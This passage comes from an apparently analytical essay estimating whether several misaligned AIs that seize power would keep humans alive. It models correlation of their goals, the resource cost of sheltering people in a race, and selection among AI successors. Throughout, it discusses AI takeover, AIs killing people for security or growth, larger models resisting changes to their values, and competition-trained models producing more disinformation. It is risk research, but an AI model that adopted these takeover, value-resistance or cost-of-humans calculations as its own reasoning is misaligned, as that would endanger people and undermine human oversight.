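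Some of the similarity remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues' pairs of answers scored above 0.8 for similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. The river metaphor appeared in 90 per cent of the original answers about time, and in 80 per cent of those that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models. However, nobody has measured how often people would give the same answer, and people have compared time to a river since ancient times. Asking for something less predictable also made the most common idea appear less often. In a similar test, Parikh asked 44 models to pick a word four times each, and 27 answered "serendipity" at least once.

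Shared mistakes are more informative than overall agreement, because models that are good at a task will agree whenever they are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In a set of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. If this trend continues, AIs capable of a takeover would be more alike than today's models.

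Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which is much like the problem of finding one payer. Up to twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms' judgements were independent, all twenty would turn down only 0.3 per cent of applicants. With the language models, all twenty turned down about 20 per cent. The formula with shared outcomes reproduces this result if w is about 0.26, so even a fairly low correlation can leave many more people rejected by every firm. Some of the agreement is legitimate, since some applicants do suit the job better, and some of it arose because firms happened to use the same model.

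### From similar answers to similar goals

None of this directly measures goals, since two AIs could both compare time to a river and want completely different things. The closest evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted preference scores to different models and found that the scores became more similar as the models grew larger. They suspect shared training text is the cause. *Value Portrait* (2025) also found similar patterns of values in 44 models, with a few exceptions. Most put benevolence, security and self-direction first.

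Similar values in tests are limited evidence about AIs that have taken over. Companies train their models to express benevolence, so the models' agreement on it may reflect only this shared goal. Training has failed to make an AI benevolent in the intended way if it takes over, and the question is whether it would fail in the same way for several AIs. Kim and colleagues' results on shared errors suggest that it might. But an exam question has only a few wrong answers, whereas training could go wrong in countless ways, only some of which would leave an AI with a little concern for people.

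How similar AIs are overall could also be a misleading guide to how similar they are in their concern for humans. AIs with very different goals could all be indifferent to humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. AIs that give nearly identical answers could still differ in whether they would spend a billionth of their resources on people, because a concern that small might never show up in a test. The shared data, methods and errors make a w near zero hard to believe, and the differences between companies make a w near 1 less likely. A value between 0.3 and 0.7 seems reasonable, but this is a judgement, and nobody has measured w for concern about humans.

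### How many AIs might share power

In late 2026, at least three companies have models close to the frontier. As of October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had both scored 169 on Epoch's index of general capability, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) listed OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, alongside it at the top of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra also came first on a separate benchmark of 206 professional tasks (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

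It is harder to tell how far behind Chinese developers are. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 per cent, but the newspaper is state-owned and a percentage does not show how many months the gap represents. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the best at cybersecurity of the models whose weights anyone can download, and that it performs about as well as the leading closed models did six to seven months earlier. Cybersecurity matters more for a takeover than most other skills. Chinese AIs might also have less hardware to run on. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China.

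Having several companies close together does not guarantee that several AIs end up in power. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first AI ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

The attack and defence times are how long each takes to prepare. In one example, with numbers chosen only for illustration, an attack takes about 6 days, a defence takes 3 days and the lag is 60 days. A single AI then wins almost every time. If an attack takes 30 days and the lag is 15, the second AI is ready in time in more than 99 per cent of cases. If an attack took a week, even a one-month lag would be too long for the second AI to be ready.

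This makes a multipolar takeover less likely, but it also limits how many AIs would share power if one did happen. They would have to be so close in capability, or so quick to defend themselves, that none could eliminate the others. Two to five AIs is a plausible range, and three is a reasonable central guess, one for each of the leading American companies. A slower takeover would leave time for more developers to catch up. People could also make many modified versions of a downloadable model, but because these would share an ancestor, they would add less to the chance that humans survive than the same number of independently trained AIs.

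The estimates for a single AI were 1, 18 and 34 per cent in the pessimistic, middle and optimistic cases. If each case has a one in three chance of being right, averaging the results as in the example of doubt about p gives the following figures.

| Chance of at least one payer | 1 AI | 2 AIs | 3 AIs | 5 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.3 | 18% | 27% | 33% | 42% |
| w = 0.5 | 18% | 24% | 29% | 35% |
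| w = 0.7 | 18% | 21% | 24% | 28% |

With three AIs and w at 0.5, the chance that at least one pays to keep people alive rises from 18 to 29 per cent. It rises from 1 to 2 per cent in the pessimistic case, from 18 to 31 in the middle case, and from 34 to 53 in the optimistic case. Learning which case is right would therefore change the estimate much more than learning whether three or five AIs would share power.

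## What keeping humans alive costs, with and without rivals

An AI that cares only slightly about people will protect them only if it gives up very little by doing so. An AI that rules alone gives up very little, because protecting people does little more than briefly delay an expansion that could go on for billions of years. But if the AI has rivals, the same delay can make it lose a large part of everything it would otherwise own.

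### The price for an AI without rivals

A lone AI has three main ways to keep people alive. It can upload them, move them into sealed shelters, or limit its industry enough to keep the Earth habitable. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt ranks them in that order by how much the AI would have to give up, from least to most.

How much an AI gives up by sheltering people depends on how long it has to hold back while they move in. Greenblatt suggests that it could expand at full speed until it had enough factories to build shelters for everyone, pause anything that would kill people until they were inside, and then carry on. He thinks this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Sparing the Earth would cause a longer delay because more of the growth would have to happen in space. In the discussion below Redwood Research's notes, he put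 that delay at under three years and probably under one. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. He added that the delay would be hours or days if AIs advanced as suddenly as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, though he finds such a sudden advance implausible.

To turn a delay into a share of resources, one has to know how quickly galaxies pass out of reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a ship that leaves later can reach fewer galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that something leaving Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, and that this limit shrinks by about one light year each year. The volume inside the limit depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of it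 lost in a year is about three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Each year of delay loses one part in 5.5 billion of the galaxies within reach, or about three of roughly 20 billion. A month's delay loses one part in 66 billion, and two days' delay loses one part in a trillion. Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people, which is as much as it would lose from a delay of between two days and five and a half years.

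| Way of keeping people alive | Delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | about 2 days | about 1 in a trillion |
| Shelters | probably under a month | under 1 in 66 billion |
| A habitable Earth | probably under a year | under 1 in 5.5 billion |

Greenblatt estimates that uploads would take about a trillionth of resources, and the two days follow from Ord's rate. This row is the least certain. Greenblatt later wrote in the discussion that the AI would have to round people up for scanning too, and that the delay seemed comparable to that for shelters. If so, an AI would save little by scanning people who would rather keep their bodies.

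Ord's rate also holds for slower ships. At a tenth of the speed of light, an AI could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but it would still lose the same share of it by waiting a month. The calculation depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model, and that the limits may not hold if it is wrong.

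Once people are safe, looking after them takes almost no extra resources. Greenblatt considers giving them a star after a few decades. Ord puts the number of stars within reach at between 10²¹ and 10²³, so an AI would lose more than ten billion times as much from a month's delay as from giving up one star, at least if it doesn't especially value resources close to Earth. As Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), a human body runs on about 100 watts, which comes to 800 gigawatts for eight billion people. A thousand times that power, to allow for growing food under lamps and everything else people use, would be about two trillionths of the Sun's output. Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion of Soares's post, thought that even several superintelligent guards for each person would not use much energy compared with the person.

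One reader of Greenblatt's notes doubted that the delay would be so short, because an AI that can't take the Earth apart has to start building its solar collectors from the Moon and then Mercury, which could be much slower. Greenblatt's outer limit of three years is meant to cover this, but it is a guess. Another reader thought matter would be too valuable as computer hardware to leave to people. They estimated that the eight tonnes needed to support one person could, as an ideal computer, do as much in a second as all existing computers do in three billion years. But eight tonnes for each of eight billion people is only about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass, so the objection doesn't apply to an AI that sets aside a share of its resources for people, only to one that counts absolute amounts.

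A patient lone AI might want to delay launching its ships anyway. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the ships faster by even one part in five billion. An AI that spent its first years improving its designs could use that time to move people to safety, giving up hardly anything extra.

### Why a low price is not enough

Some people infer from the size of the Solar System that AIs would leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky answers them with a price of his own. Suppose that an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors but leaves a gap so that light still reaches the Earth. The share of sunlight it gives up is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit:

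πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here R is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave the gap to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with 170 billion dollars, for 77 dollars. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't pay unless he wants what the money buys. Similarly, an AI will leave the gap only if it cares about people or about something that depends on them.

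The sunlight is also a trivial part of what an AI would lose by sparing the Earth, and nearly all of the loss comes from the delay. An industry that doubles every year makes up for a fractional loss of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in about a fiftieth of a second.

Several readers objected to the comparison because Arnault does give money away, about 100 million dollars by one reader's count, and because people would only be asking the AI to let them keep something they already have. Others replied that Arnault chooses causes he values, and that nothing makes humans a likely choice for an AI. Yudkowsky's point still holds despite these objections, but it refutes only the idea that the size of the Solar System protects people. It doesn't answer Christiano's argument, which gives a reason why the AI might want to use resources to keep people alive.

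Even an AI that cares enough to spend resources on keeping people alive could fail to do so. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never carry out tiny priorities well when these take few resources and are unrelated to their main work. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, and that this kind of failure is plausible but unlikely.

John Clark Levin doubts that the cost of keeping people alive should be measured in galaxies. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and an AI would then kill them for its own security, even if sheltering them took few resources. Like Soares's argument about security, this is strongest while the AIs are not yet far ahead of humans. Levin also expects that a rogue AI might not weigh costs rationally, since current models that defy people have usually lapsed into a hallucinating or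 malicious persona. If that is right, every estimate based on cost is somewhat too hopeful, whether there is one AI or many.

### The same delay in a race

A lone AI that waits still gets almost everything, only a little later, but an AI with rivals may lose part of it to them in the meantime.

Christiano's argument about conflict depends on this difference. If all the AIs start expanding three days late, they lose less than two trillionths of what they could reach. If only one is late, the others can claim some of its share, and in a war it might lose everything. Each AI may therefore have too much to lose by sparing people on its own, even if the group would lose almost nothing by sparing them together. Christiano gives much the same explanation for killings by weak AIs during a takeover, when speed or human resources could decide the outcome. Soares replied that he did not expect long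 fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. But in a takeover by many AIs, none has gained that advantage, so his reply doesn't apply.

How much a delay costs depends on how fast industry grows. Suppose that two AIs with equal industries are racing to claim a fixed pool of resources, and that each will get a share in proportion to the size of its industry. Both industries double in a time T. One AI stops growing for a time d to protect people and then resumes at the old rate. By then its rival's industry is larger by a factor of 2^(d/T), and the ratio stays the same from then on. The share of the AI that paused is

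s = 1 / (1 + 2^(d/T))

| Industry doubles every | Share after a 3-day pause | After a 4-week pause | After a 1-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 49.9% | 49% | 33% |
| 4 weeks | 48% | 33% | 0.01% |
| Week | 43% | 6% | practically 0 |

If both AIs pause for four weeks, each keeps its 50 per cent and loses only about one part in 70 billion, the same as a lone AI would.

Even in the mildest race, an AI must give up far more to protect people than it would without rivals. If industry doubles every year, an AI that pauses for four weeks loses 2.7 per cent of what it would otherwise have had, about two billion times what a lone AI would lose. If industry doubles every four weeks, it loses a third, and if industry doubles every week, it loses 88 per cent. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for people would not pause in any of these cases. Greenblatt gives a 30 per cent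 chance to a stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of an AI's resources, but even that might not be enough.

Delays of a few days matter much less in this model. An AI that pauses for three days keeps a 43 per cent share even when industry doubles every week. It would lose most of its share only if industry doubled in about a day, or if a small lead were enough to win the whole contest. Having more rivals makes a delay slightly more harmful. With three equal AIs, the share of one that pauses for four weeks falls from 33 per cent to 32, 20 or 3 per cent in the three cases.

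An AI also doesn't need to stop completely to keep people alive. If it spent a tenth of its output on shelters for four weeks and kept investing the rest, it would fall behind roughly as much as if it had stopped completely for three days. It can also build shelters without its rivals' help, but it can't keep the Earth habitable by holding back its own factories while theirs overheat the planet.

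The most important assumption is that both industries grow at the same rate after the pause. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines it for countries. If all economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same. If an economy grows faster as it gets bigger, the leader's relative advantage increases. Suppose the leading AI's industry takes a year to double, then six months, then three, and so on. Mathematically, it would become infinite after two years, so the pattern must break down before then. The AI that paused follows the same path four weeks behind. Its share of their combined industry is 49 per cent when the pause ends, 33 per cent when the leading AI is four weeks from the two-year point, and 17 per cent when the leading AI is one week from it.

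Copying can prevent this, because a country that is behind can copy technology that the leader had to invent. Forethought treats this as the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow all the others. If growth speeds up because of inventions that both AIs soon have, the one that paused stays close to 49 per cent. Countries struggle to keep inventions secret because their companies want to sell them abroad, but an AI made up of copies with the same goals would probably find secrecy easier.

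### How fast industry might double

The most detailed estimate is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), which uses the US government's tables for 2017 of what 402 industries buy from each other to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. It finds that output would double roughly every year. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers to run them. An economy that builds its own workers can put most of its output into more machines. Construction times lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If half of output went to consumption, it would be about 20 months.

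The longer calculation in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) estimates how much different limits could slow this growth. If factories run as hard as they could in an emergency, output doubles in about ten and a half months. Poorer ores would reduce growth only slightly. Running out of oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining supply. According to Binder, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. One reader thought advanced chips could be the bottleneck, since their factories are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, but the reader still doubted that more spending could overcome the delays.

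Early growth would be slower, because the robots and the factories to build them don't exist yet. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years, and that a shortage of precision gears limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. While industry doubles every three years, a four-week pause by one of two equal AIs would reduce its share by less than half a percentage point.

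Later growth could be much faster, because Binder's estimate assumes no new technology and AIs able to take over the world would probably invent a great deal. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for weekly doubling and describes three stages, in which AIs first direct human workers, then run factories that copy themselves, and finally build things atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, use how fast living things multiply as a guide to the limit. One reader correctly objected that evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. But fast-growing organisms show only that something can copy itself quickly. A duckweed plant that doubles in two days does not have to make rockets or computer chips. Today's solar panels also take months to generate the energy used to make them, so weekly doubling would require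 a very different source of power.

Yearly doubling is therefore the best-supported case for the first years after a takeover. Doubling every four weeks is plausible once AIs have had some years to improve production. Weekly doubling is possible, but little evidence supports it.

Timing matters because industry threatens the climate only after it has grown a great deal. It would have to double about nine times from today's level before its waste heat warmed the Earth by 6 kelvin, and by then it may be doubling faster than once a year. Suppose that shelters for everyone took ten years of the world's present output. An AI that owned half of industry could build them with two weeks of its output when industry was 500 times its present size, or with ten weeks of its output when industry was 100 times its present size. If industry doubled yearly, the AI's share would fall to 49.3 per cent in the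 first case and 46.5 per cent in the second. The AI loses less of its share by waiting as long as growth stays steady, but if it waits too long, it may have to build during the fastest and most dangerous part of the race.

### When a payer would have slack

An AI whose share falls from 50 to 33 per cent has fewer resources, but it still has enough to spare that it can pause if its rivals can't push it aside. Whether it chooses to give up resources to keep people alive depends on how much it cares about them.

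How far an AI can safely fall behind its rivals while keeping people alive depends largely on the strength of defence. Suppose an attacker needs k times the defender's industry to defeat it. If two AIs start out equal, the one keeping people alive can safely fall behind by log₂ k doublings. For k = 3 that is about 1.6 doublings, so it can pause its growth for up to 19 months if industry doubles every year, six weeks if it doubles every four weeks, and 11 days if it doubles every week. A four-week pause would be safe in the first two cases, but in the third it would let the rival defeat it. With three equal AIs, the other two could join forces against it and would start with twice its industry, which would shorten the safe pause to seven months, a little over two weeks, or four days.

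Open war would leave AIs with almost nothing to spare for keeping people alive. Military strength depends on production, and small differences can decide a war between nearly equal sides. In Frederick Lanchester's simple 1916 model of battle, a side with 5 per cent more units destroys the other completely and keeps almost a third of its own. A side that stops growing for four weeks falls behind by about that much, even if industry doubles only once a year. AIs at war might also seize the power stations and farmland that people depend on. One reader of Redwood Research's notes feared that an AI might start a nuclear war as the quickest route to power, and that it would accept more risk if it expected a rival to strike first.

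An AI also loses its slack if resources belong to whoever reaches them first. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an AI that claimed most of the Solar System would have far more energy than one that stayed on Earth. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of the world's output could take more than 90 per cent of the Solar System. If it could, an AI that fell four weeks behind by keeping people alive might lose nearly everything, because trips between planets take only months or years.

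A head start matters less when the destination is farther away. At a tenth of the speed of light, a ship takes about 42 years to reach the nearest star. A rival that launches four weeks later arrives first if its ship is 0.2 per cent faster. For a galaxy a billion light years away, being faster by one part in 130 billion is enough. Who reaches a distant galaxy first therefore depends far more on the quality of the ships than on the launch date, unless everyone's ships are already as fast as physics allows. But a payer that lost the Solar System might never be able to launch a ship.

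An impatient AI may be unwilling to accept even a safe delay. An AI that values resources 10 per cent less for every year it has to wait would count a one-month delay as a loss of almost 1 per cent of their total value, more than 500 million times what a patient AI would lose. This is true whether or not the AI has rivals. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they gain less from a distant future and have more reason to accept deals with people.

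By contrast, an AI that protects people could have plenty of resources to spare if each AI held secure territory, on Earth and beyond, that the others could not profitably attack. The others' faster growth would then not reduce what it had. Agreed shares of space would have the same effect if the AIs kept to them. If the division of space no longer depended on who grew fastest, an AI protecting people would give up no more than a lone AI would, and even very slight concern for people could be enough. Without such borders or shares, the pressure to keep growing would be strong. Binder expects countries and companies that own automated industry to reinvest most of what it produces just to stay competitive.

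Greenblatt puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough to keep people alive at about 20 per cent, because of impatience, uncoordinated races or mistakes. He lowers this to 15 per cent because some AIs would care enough to keep people alive anyway. Both figures cover takeovers of every kind, including those by a single AI, where there is no race. The chance that a willing AI can't spare the resources must therefore be higher when several AIs share power.

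Several AIs are most likely to end up sharing power where defence is strong, and strong defence also makes it easier for one of them to spend resources on protecting people without being overtaken by rivals. But the balance could break down later, as growth speeds up or the AIs expand into space, so its ability to do this safely is probably far from certain. A reasonable central guess is that in about 60 per cent of multipolar takeovers, an AI could protect people without losing its position, though anything from 30 to 85 per cent is defensible. In some of those cases it would still have to give up several per cent of its future resources, which only an AI with a strong concern for people would do.

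## Whether concern for humans survives long competition among AIs

An AI that is able to protect people in the first years after a takeover may have successors that don't want to. Within one human lifetime, the AIs in power could redesign themselves hundreds of times. If successors that care about people keep losing power to those that don't, concern for people could disappear without any AI deciding to give it up.

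### How selection among AIs would work

Suppose an AI copies itself to run ten industrial regions. The copies start out with the same goals, but each retrains for its local work and designs its own successors, so small differences appear. One regional AI turns down projects that would overheat a nearby city, while another approves everything. The permissive one builds factories faster and uses them to run more copies of itself. Its successors inherit its permissiveness and also grow faster, so their share of all AIs rises with each generation until nearly every AI descends from the permissive one.

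Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in a 2023 paper that competition among AIs would favour selfish ones. An AI that will never break the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught, so the second will tend to do better and spread. AIs might also produce a new generation in minutes, rather than the decades humans take. Hendrycks was mainly discussing companies and armies that choose among AIs while humans are still in charge. His argument is weaker after a takeover, because the AIs then choose their own successors, and an AI that cares about something has a reason to build successors that care about it too. But an AI that builds its successors carelessly could still end up with ones that don't.

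Selection could also undo a transition that starts well. Suppose the first powerful AIs are fairly kind, their defences stop runaway machines, and they all agree to leave the Earth alone. If even one lineage expands as fast as it can, it will produce descendants that do the same. The kinder AIs can ignore this while the solar system still has unclaimed material. When that runs out, the Earth becomes a target, and the AIs deciding whether to honour the agreement are many generations removed from those that made it. Most biological humans could then be dead, uploaded without real consent, or changed beyond recognition within a few decades.

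A very slight concern for people looks especially easy to lose, because it doesn't help an AI gain resources. On this view, slight concern saves people in a multipolar world only if some of the early AIs have it and the AIs learn to make binding agreements before many generations pass.

### How much growth a small concern costs

Whether selection can remove a concern depends on how much the concern slows an AI's growth. Suppose that two groups of AIs start with equal industries, and that caring about people slows one group's growth by a fraction e. By the time the other group has doubled k times, the carers have doubled only k(1 − e) times. Their size relative to the others is therefore

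r = 2^(−ek)

| Growth penalty | Relative size after 10 doublings | After 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 93% |
| 1% | 93% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.1% |

A hundred doublings is close to all the growth physically possible. Human industry now gives off about 20 trillion watts, which would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. Using every star within reach would take another 70 to 76 doublings, by Ord's count. If concern for humans slowed the carers' growth by one billionth, their relative size would halve only after a billion doublings. Slower growth therefore can't be what eliminates a very slight concern.

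The larger penalties in the table describe an AI that gives up the same share of its growth for ever. Keeping people alive doesn't require that, unless the number of people grows as fast as industry does. If supporting them takes 10 per cent of an AI's output at first, it takes 5 per cent after one doubling and 2.5 per cent after two. Added together, these penalties come to a fifth of one doubling:

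0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2

The AI's relative size then settles at 2^(−0.2), or 87 per cent, however long the competition lasts. A gap of that size could decide an open war, but it would not eliminate the AIs that care about humans through competition.

If a rival's weapons multiply along with its industry, the guards protecting people from it have to multiply too, and guarding could keep taking up 1 or even 10 per cent of an AI's growth. For as long as the arms race continued, selection would then work against AIs that protect people. Pausing to build shelters delays an AI only once, although in a fast race one delay can be enough to ruin it.

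### How AIs could lose a concern that costs almost nothing

An AI's goals can also change by accident. Copying errors are unlikely to cause this, because computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the differences, which makes lasting mutations far rarer than in living things. Redesign is more dangerous, because an AI that builds a successor with a new architecture may have no way to transfer its goals exactly, and may have to train and test the successor much as developers do now.

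Suppose each redesign of an AI has a chance m of removing its concern for people, and that nothing restores it. The chance that the concern remains after g redesigns is (1 − m)^g.

| Chance of loss at each redesign | Concern remains after 20 redesigns | After 200 redesigns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% |
| 1% | 82% | 13% |
| 5% | 36% | practically 0 |

Traits that a population has lost can return through random change. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates people who choose AI assistants and copy the choices of more successful users. In each generation, the choice of model and the assistant's attitude each have a 0.25 per cent chance of changing at random. Over 2,000 generations, the population keeps fluctuating and never settles on a single type. Concern for people might reappear among AIs in the same way, but it would not help people who had already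 died.

Competition may also make AIs less careful about their successors' goals. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* describes a possible advantage of bad values, which is that an AI that doesn't care what its successors want can avoid the effort of keeping their goals stable. It could also adopt a powerful new design immediately, while a more careful rival was still testing it. An AI that gives people only a billionth of its concern might never check whether a successor shares that concern. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models opposed changes to their values, which suggests that more capable AIs might take more care.

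Finally, concern could disappear because it accompanies another trait that does slow an AI down. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced an effect of this kind in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In each run, twenty agents based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved sums with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a rewritten version of a successful agent's. They never told the agents how payment worked.

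Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market that punished mistakes, but fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the market that charged for length, even though right and wrong answers paid the same there. Agents that worked through the sums wrote more, so they went bankrupt and left no successors. When the experimenters removed agents at random as a control, accuracy went from 38 to 67 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. The collapse therefore came from selection, not from the rewriting. In eight of the ten runs that charged for length, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

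Concern for people might be lost like this if it came with a reluctance to use force or a habit of thinking for a long time before acting. If it came with a useful trait, such as keeping promises, it would spread along with that trait. But selection in this experiment was extremely harsh. In the market that charged for length, the average agent at first lost about 209 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round.

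### Competing first and caring later

A patient AI can avoid being outcompeted by doing whatever its most ruthless rival does and acting on its own values only once the competition is over. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gave this idea its name. Carlsmith illustrates it with a utilitarian AI and an AI that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally build.

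The argument is strong when applied to the settlement of space. A ship that can found a new colony has to carry engines, fuel, factories and a great deal of data, so instructions about what to do when the expansion ends would add almost nothing to its load. If they slowed the ship by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years. The number of galaxies within reach is also limited, so small disadvantages can't build up forever.

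Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. He distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race, in which every side would prefer smaller arsenals and so has a reason to agree to stop. He is optimistic that advanced AIs could avoid many races of this kind. The second is competition with an AI that has what he calls "locust-like" values. Such an AI wants growth for its own sake, so it has no reason to agree to stop. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. An AI that wanted to use the galaxy for something else could match that speed only by burning it too.

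How much this matters depends on whether burning resources gives an advantage and whether defenders can hold what they have. Carlsmith regards both as open questions about the physics of space travel and war. He concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition from such AIs, though the amount of control this would take frightens him. His talk is about good values in general, and it assumes developers have learned to give AIs the goals they intend. After a takeover by misaligned AIs, nobody would have chosen the AIs' goals, so locust-like values might be more common.

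Protecting people is also harder to postpone than most goals. An AI that wants paperclips can wait billions of years to make them, but one that wants the people alive today to survive has to protect them the whole time, even while growing industry overheats the Earth. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail biological humans as a "unique vulnerability" of good values. Rivals could threaten the people an AI cares about more easily than they could threaten paperclips that don't exist yet.

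The AI can still put off most of its generosity. It could shelter 10,000 people, enough to avoid extinction, and compete at nearly full speed. If each person needed a thousand times the power that a human body uses, 10,000 people would need one gigawatt, about as much as a large power station produces and 1/20,000 of what industry uses today. If shelters for everyone took ten years of the world's present output, shelters for 10,000 would take less than seven minutes at the same output per person, and perhaps somewhat more because small projects are less efficient. Patience therefore works well against the risk of extinction, but it does little for the other eight billion people, whose survival depends on what the AI gives up early on.

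### Whether competition can sustain kindness

Competition can also produce cooperation. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a talk, Beren Millidge argues that human values came from competition. Humans evolved under severe pressure and still developed affection, friendship and a sense of fairness. According to Millidge, this happened because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't, and feelings such as anger and envy help groups punish cheats.

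Millidge also doubts that competition makes everyone alike. When one species does very well, others gain by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks as it spreads. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. Millidge is less hopeful about slack. He argues that when living things have it, their traits drift at random, and most of the changes are for the worse. If this is also true of AIs, slack would keep rivals from outcompeting an AI that spends resources on human survival, but it would also leave that AI's goals open to accidental change.

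Cooperative values develop only under certain conditions, which Millidge says include roughly equal power, gains from trade, ways to prevent cheating, memory of past dealings and good communication. AIs might meet some of these better than humans do, because they could exchange thoughts directly, inspect one another's code and remember betrayals forever. But cooperation also has to rest on general rules, such as not stealing, which humans follow partly because they can't work out every case in which stealing would benefit them. An AI with enough computing power might calculate the best moment to betray a partner and not need such rules. AIs might also merge, which would remove the separate parties that the theory assumes.

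Humans would meet few of these conditions. After a takeover they would have almost no power, little to trade and no way to communicate as fast as AIs do. Readers of the talk objected that trust and affection among AIs need not extend to people. One pointed out that corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world of only corporations would be dead. Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to the society of AIs, but after a takeover that would require the AIs' permission.

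The formal model in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) helps show when restraint could last. All copies of an AI follow the same policy and face the same situation in each generation, and selection favours the policy with the fastest long-run growth. Suppose that ruthless copies succeed in nine generations out of ten, restrained copies succeed in the tenth, and copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. A lineage of purely ruthless copies grows fastest for a while and then dies out. The best long-run policy is for one copy in ten to show restraint. Selection can therefore preserve a trait that usually fails, as long as it sometimes succeeds. Restraint towards other AIs would sometimes help a lineage because those AIs can retaliate, but restraint towards humans would help only if some powerful AI punished those who harmed humans, or if AIs followed general rules that happened to cover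 humans.

Millidge's case is therefore stronger for cooperation among AIs than for kindness to people. Cooperation would still improve people's chances somewhat, because AIs that cooperate are more likely to end the races that make it harder to protect people. Millidge's case also gives some support to Christiano's view that kindness has many possible causes.

### How current models behave under competition

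Several experiments have tested whether competition makes language models behave worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences. Each model wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts from the same facts, and 20 simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The model then trained on the winning texts. One version of the method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, and this version usually won more contests. GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content. The table gives the results for this version, with the gain measured in contests against the original model.

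| Task and model | Gain in share of contests won | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
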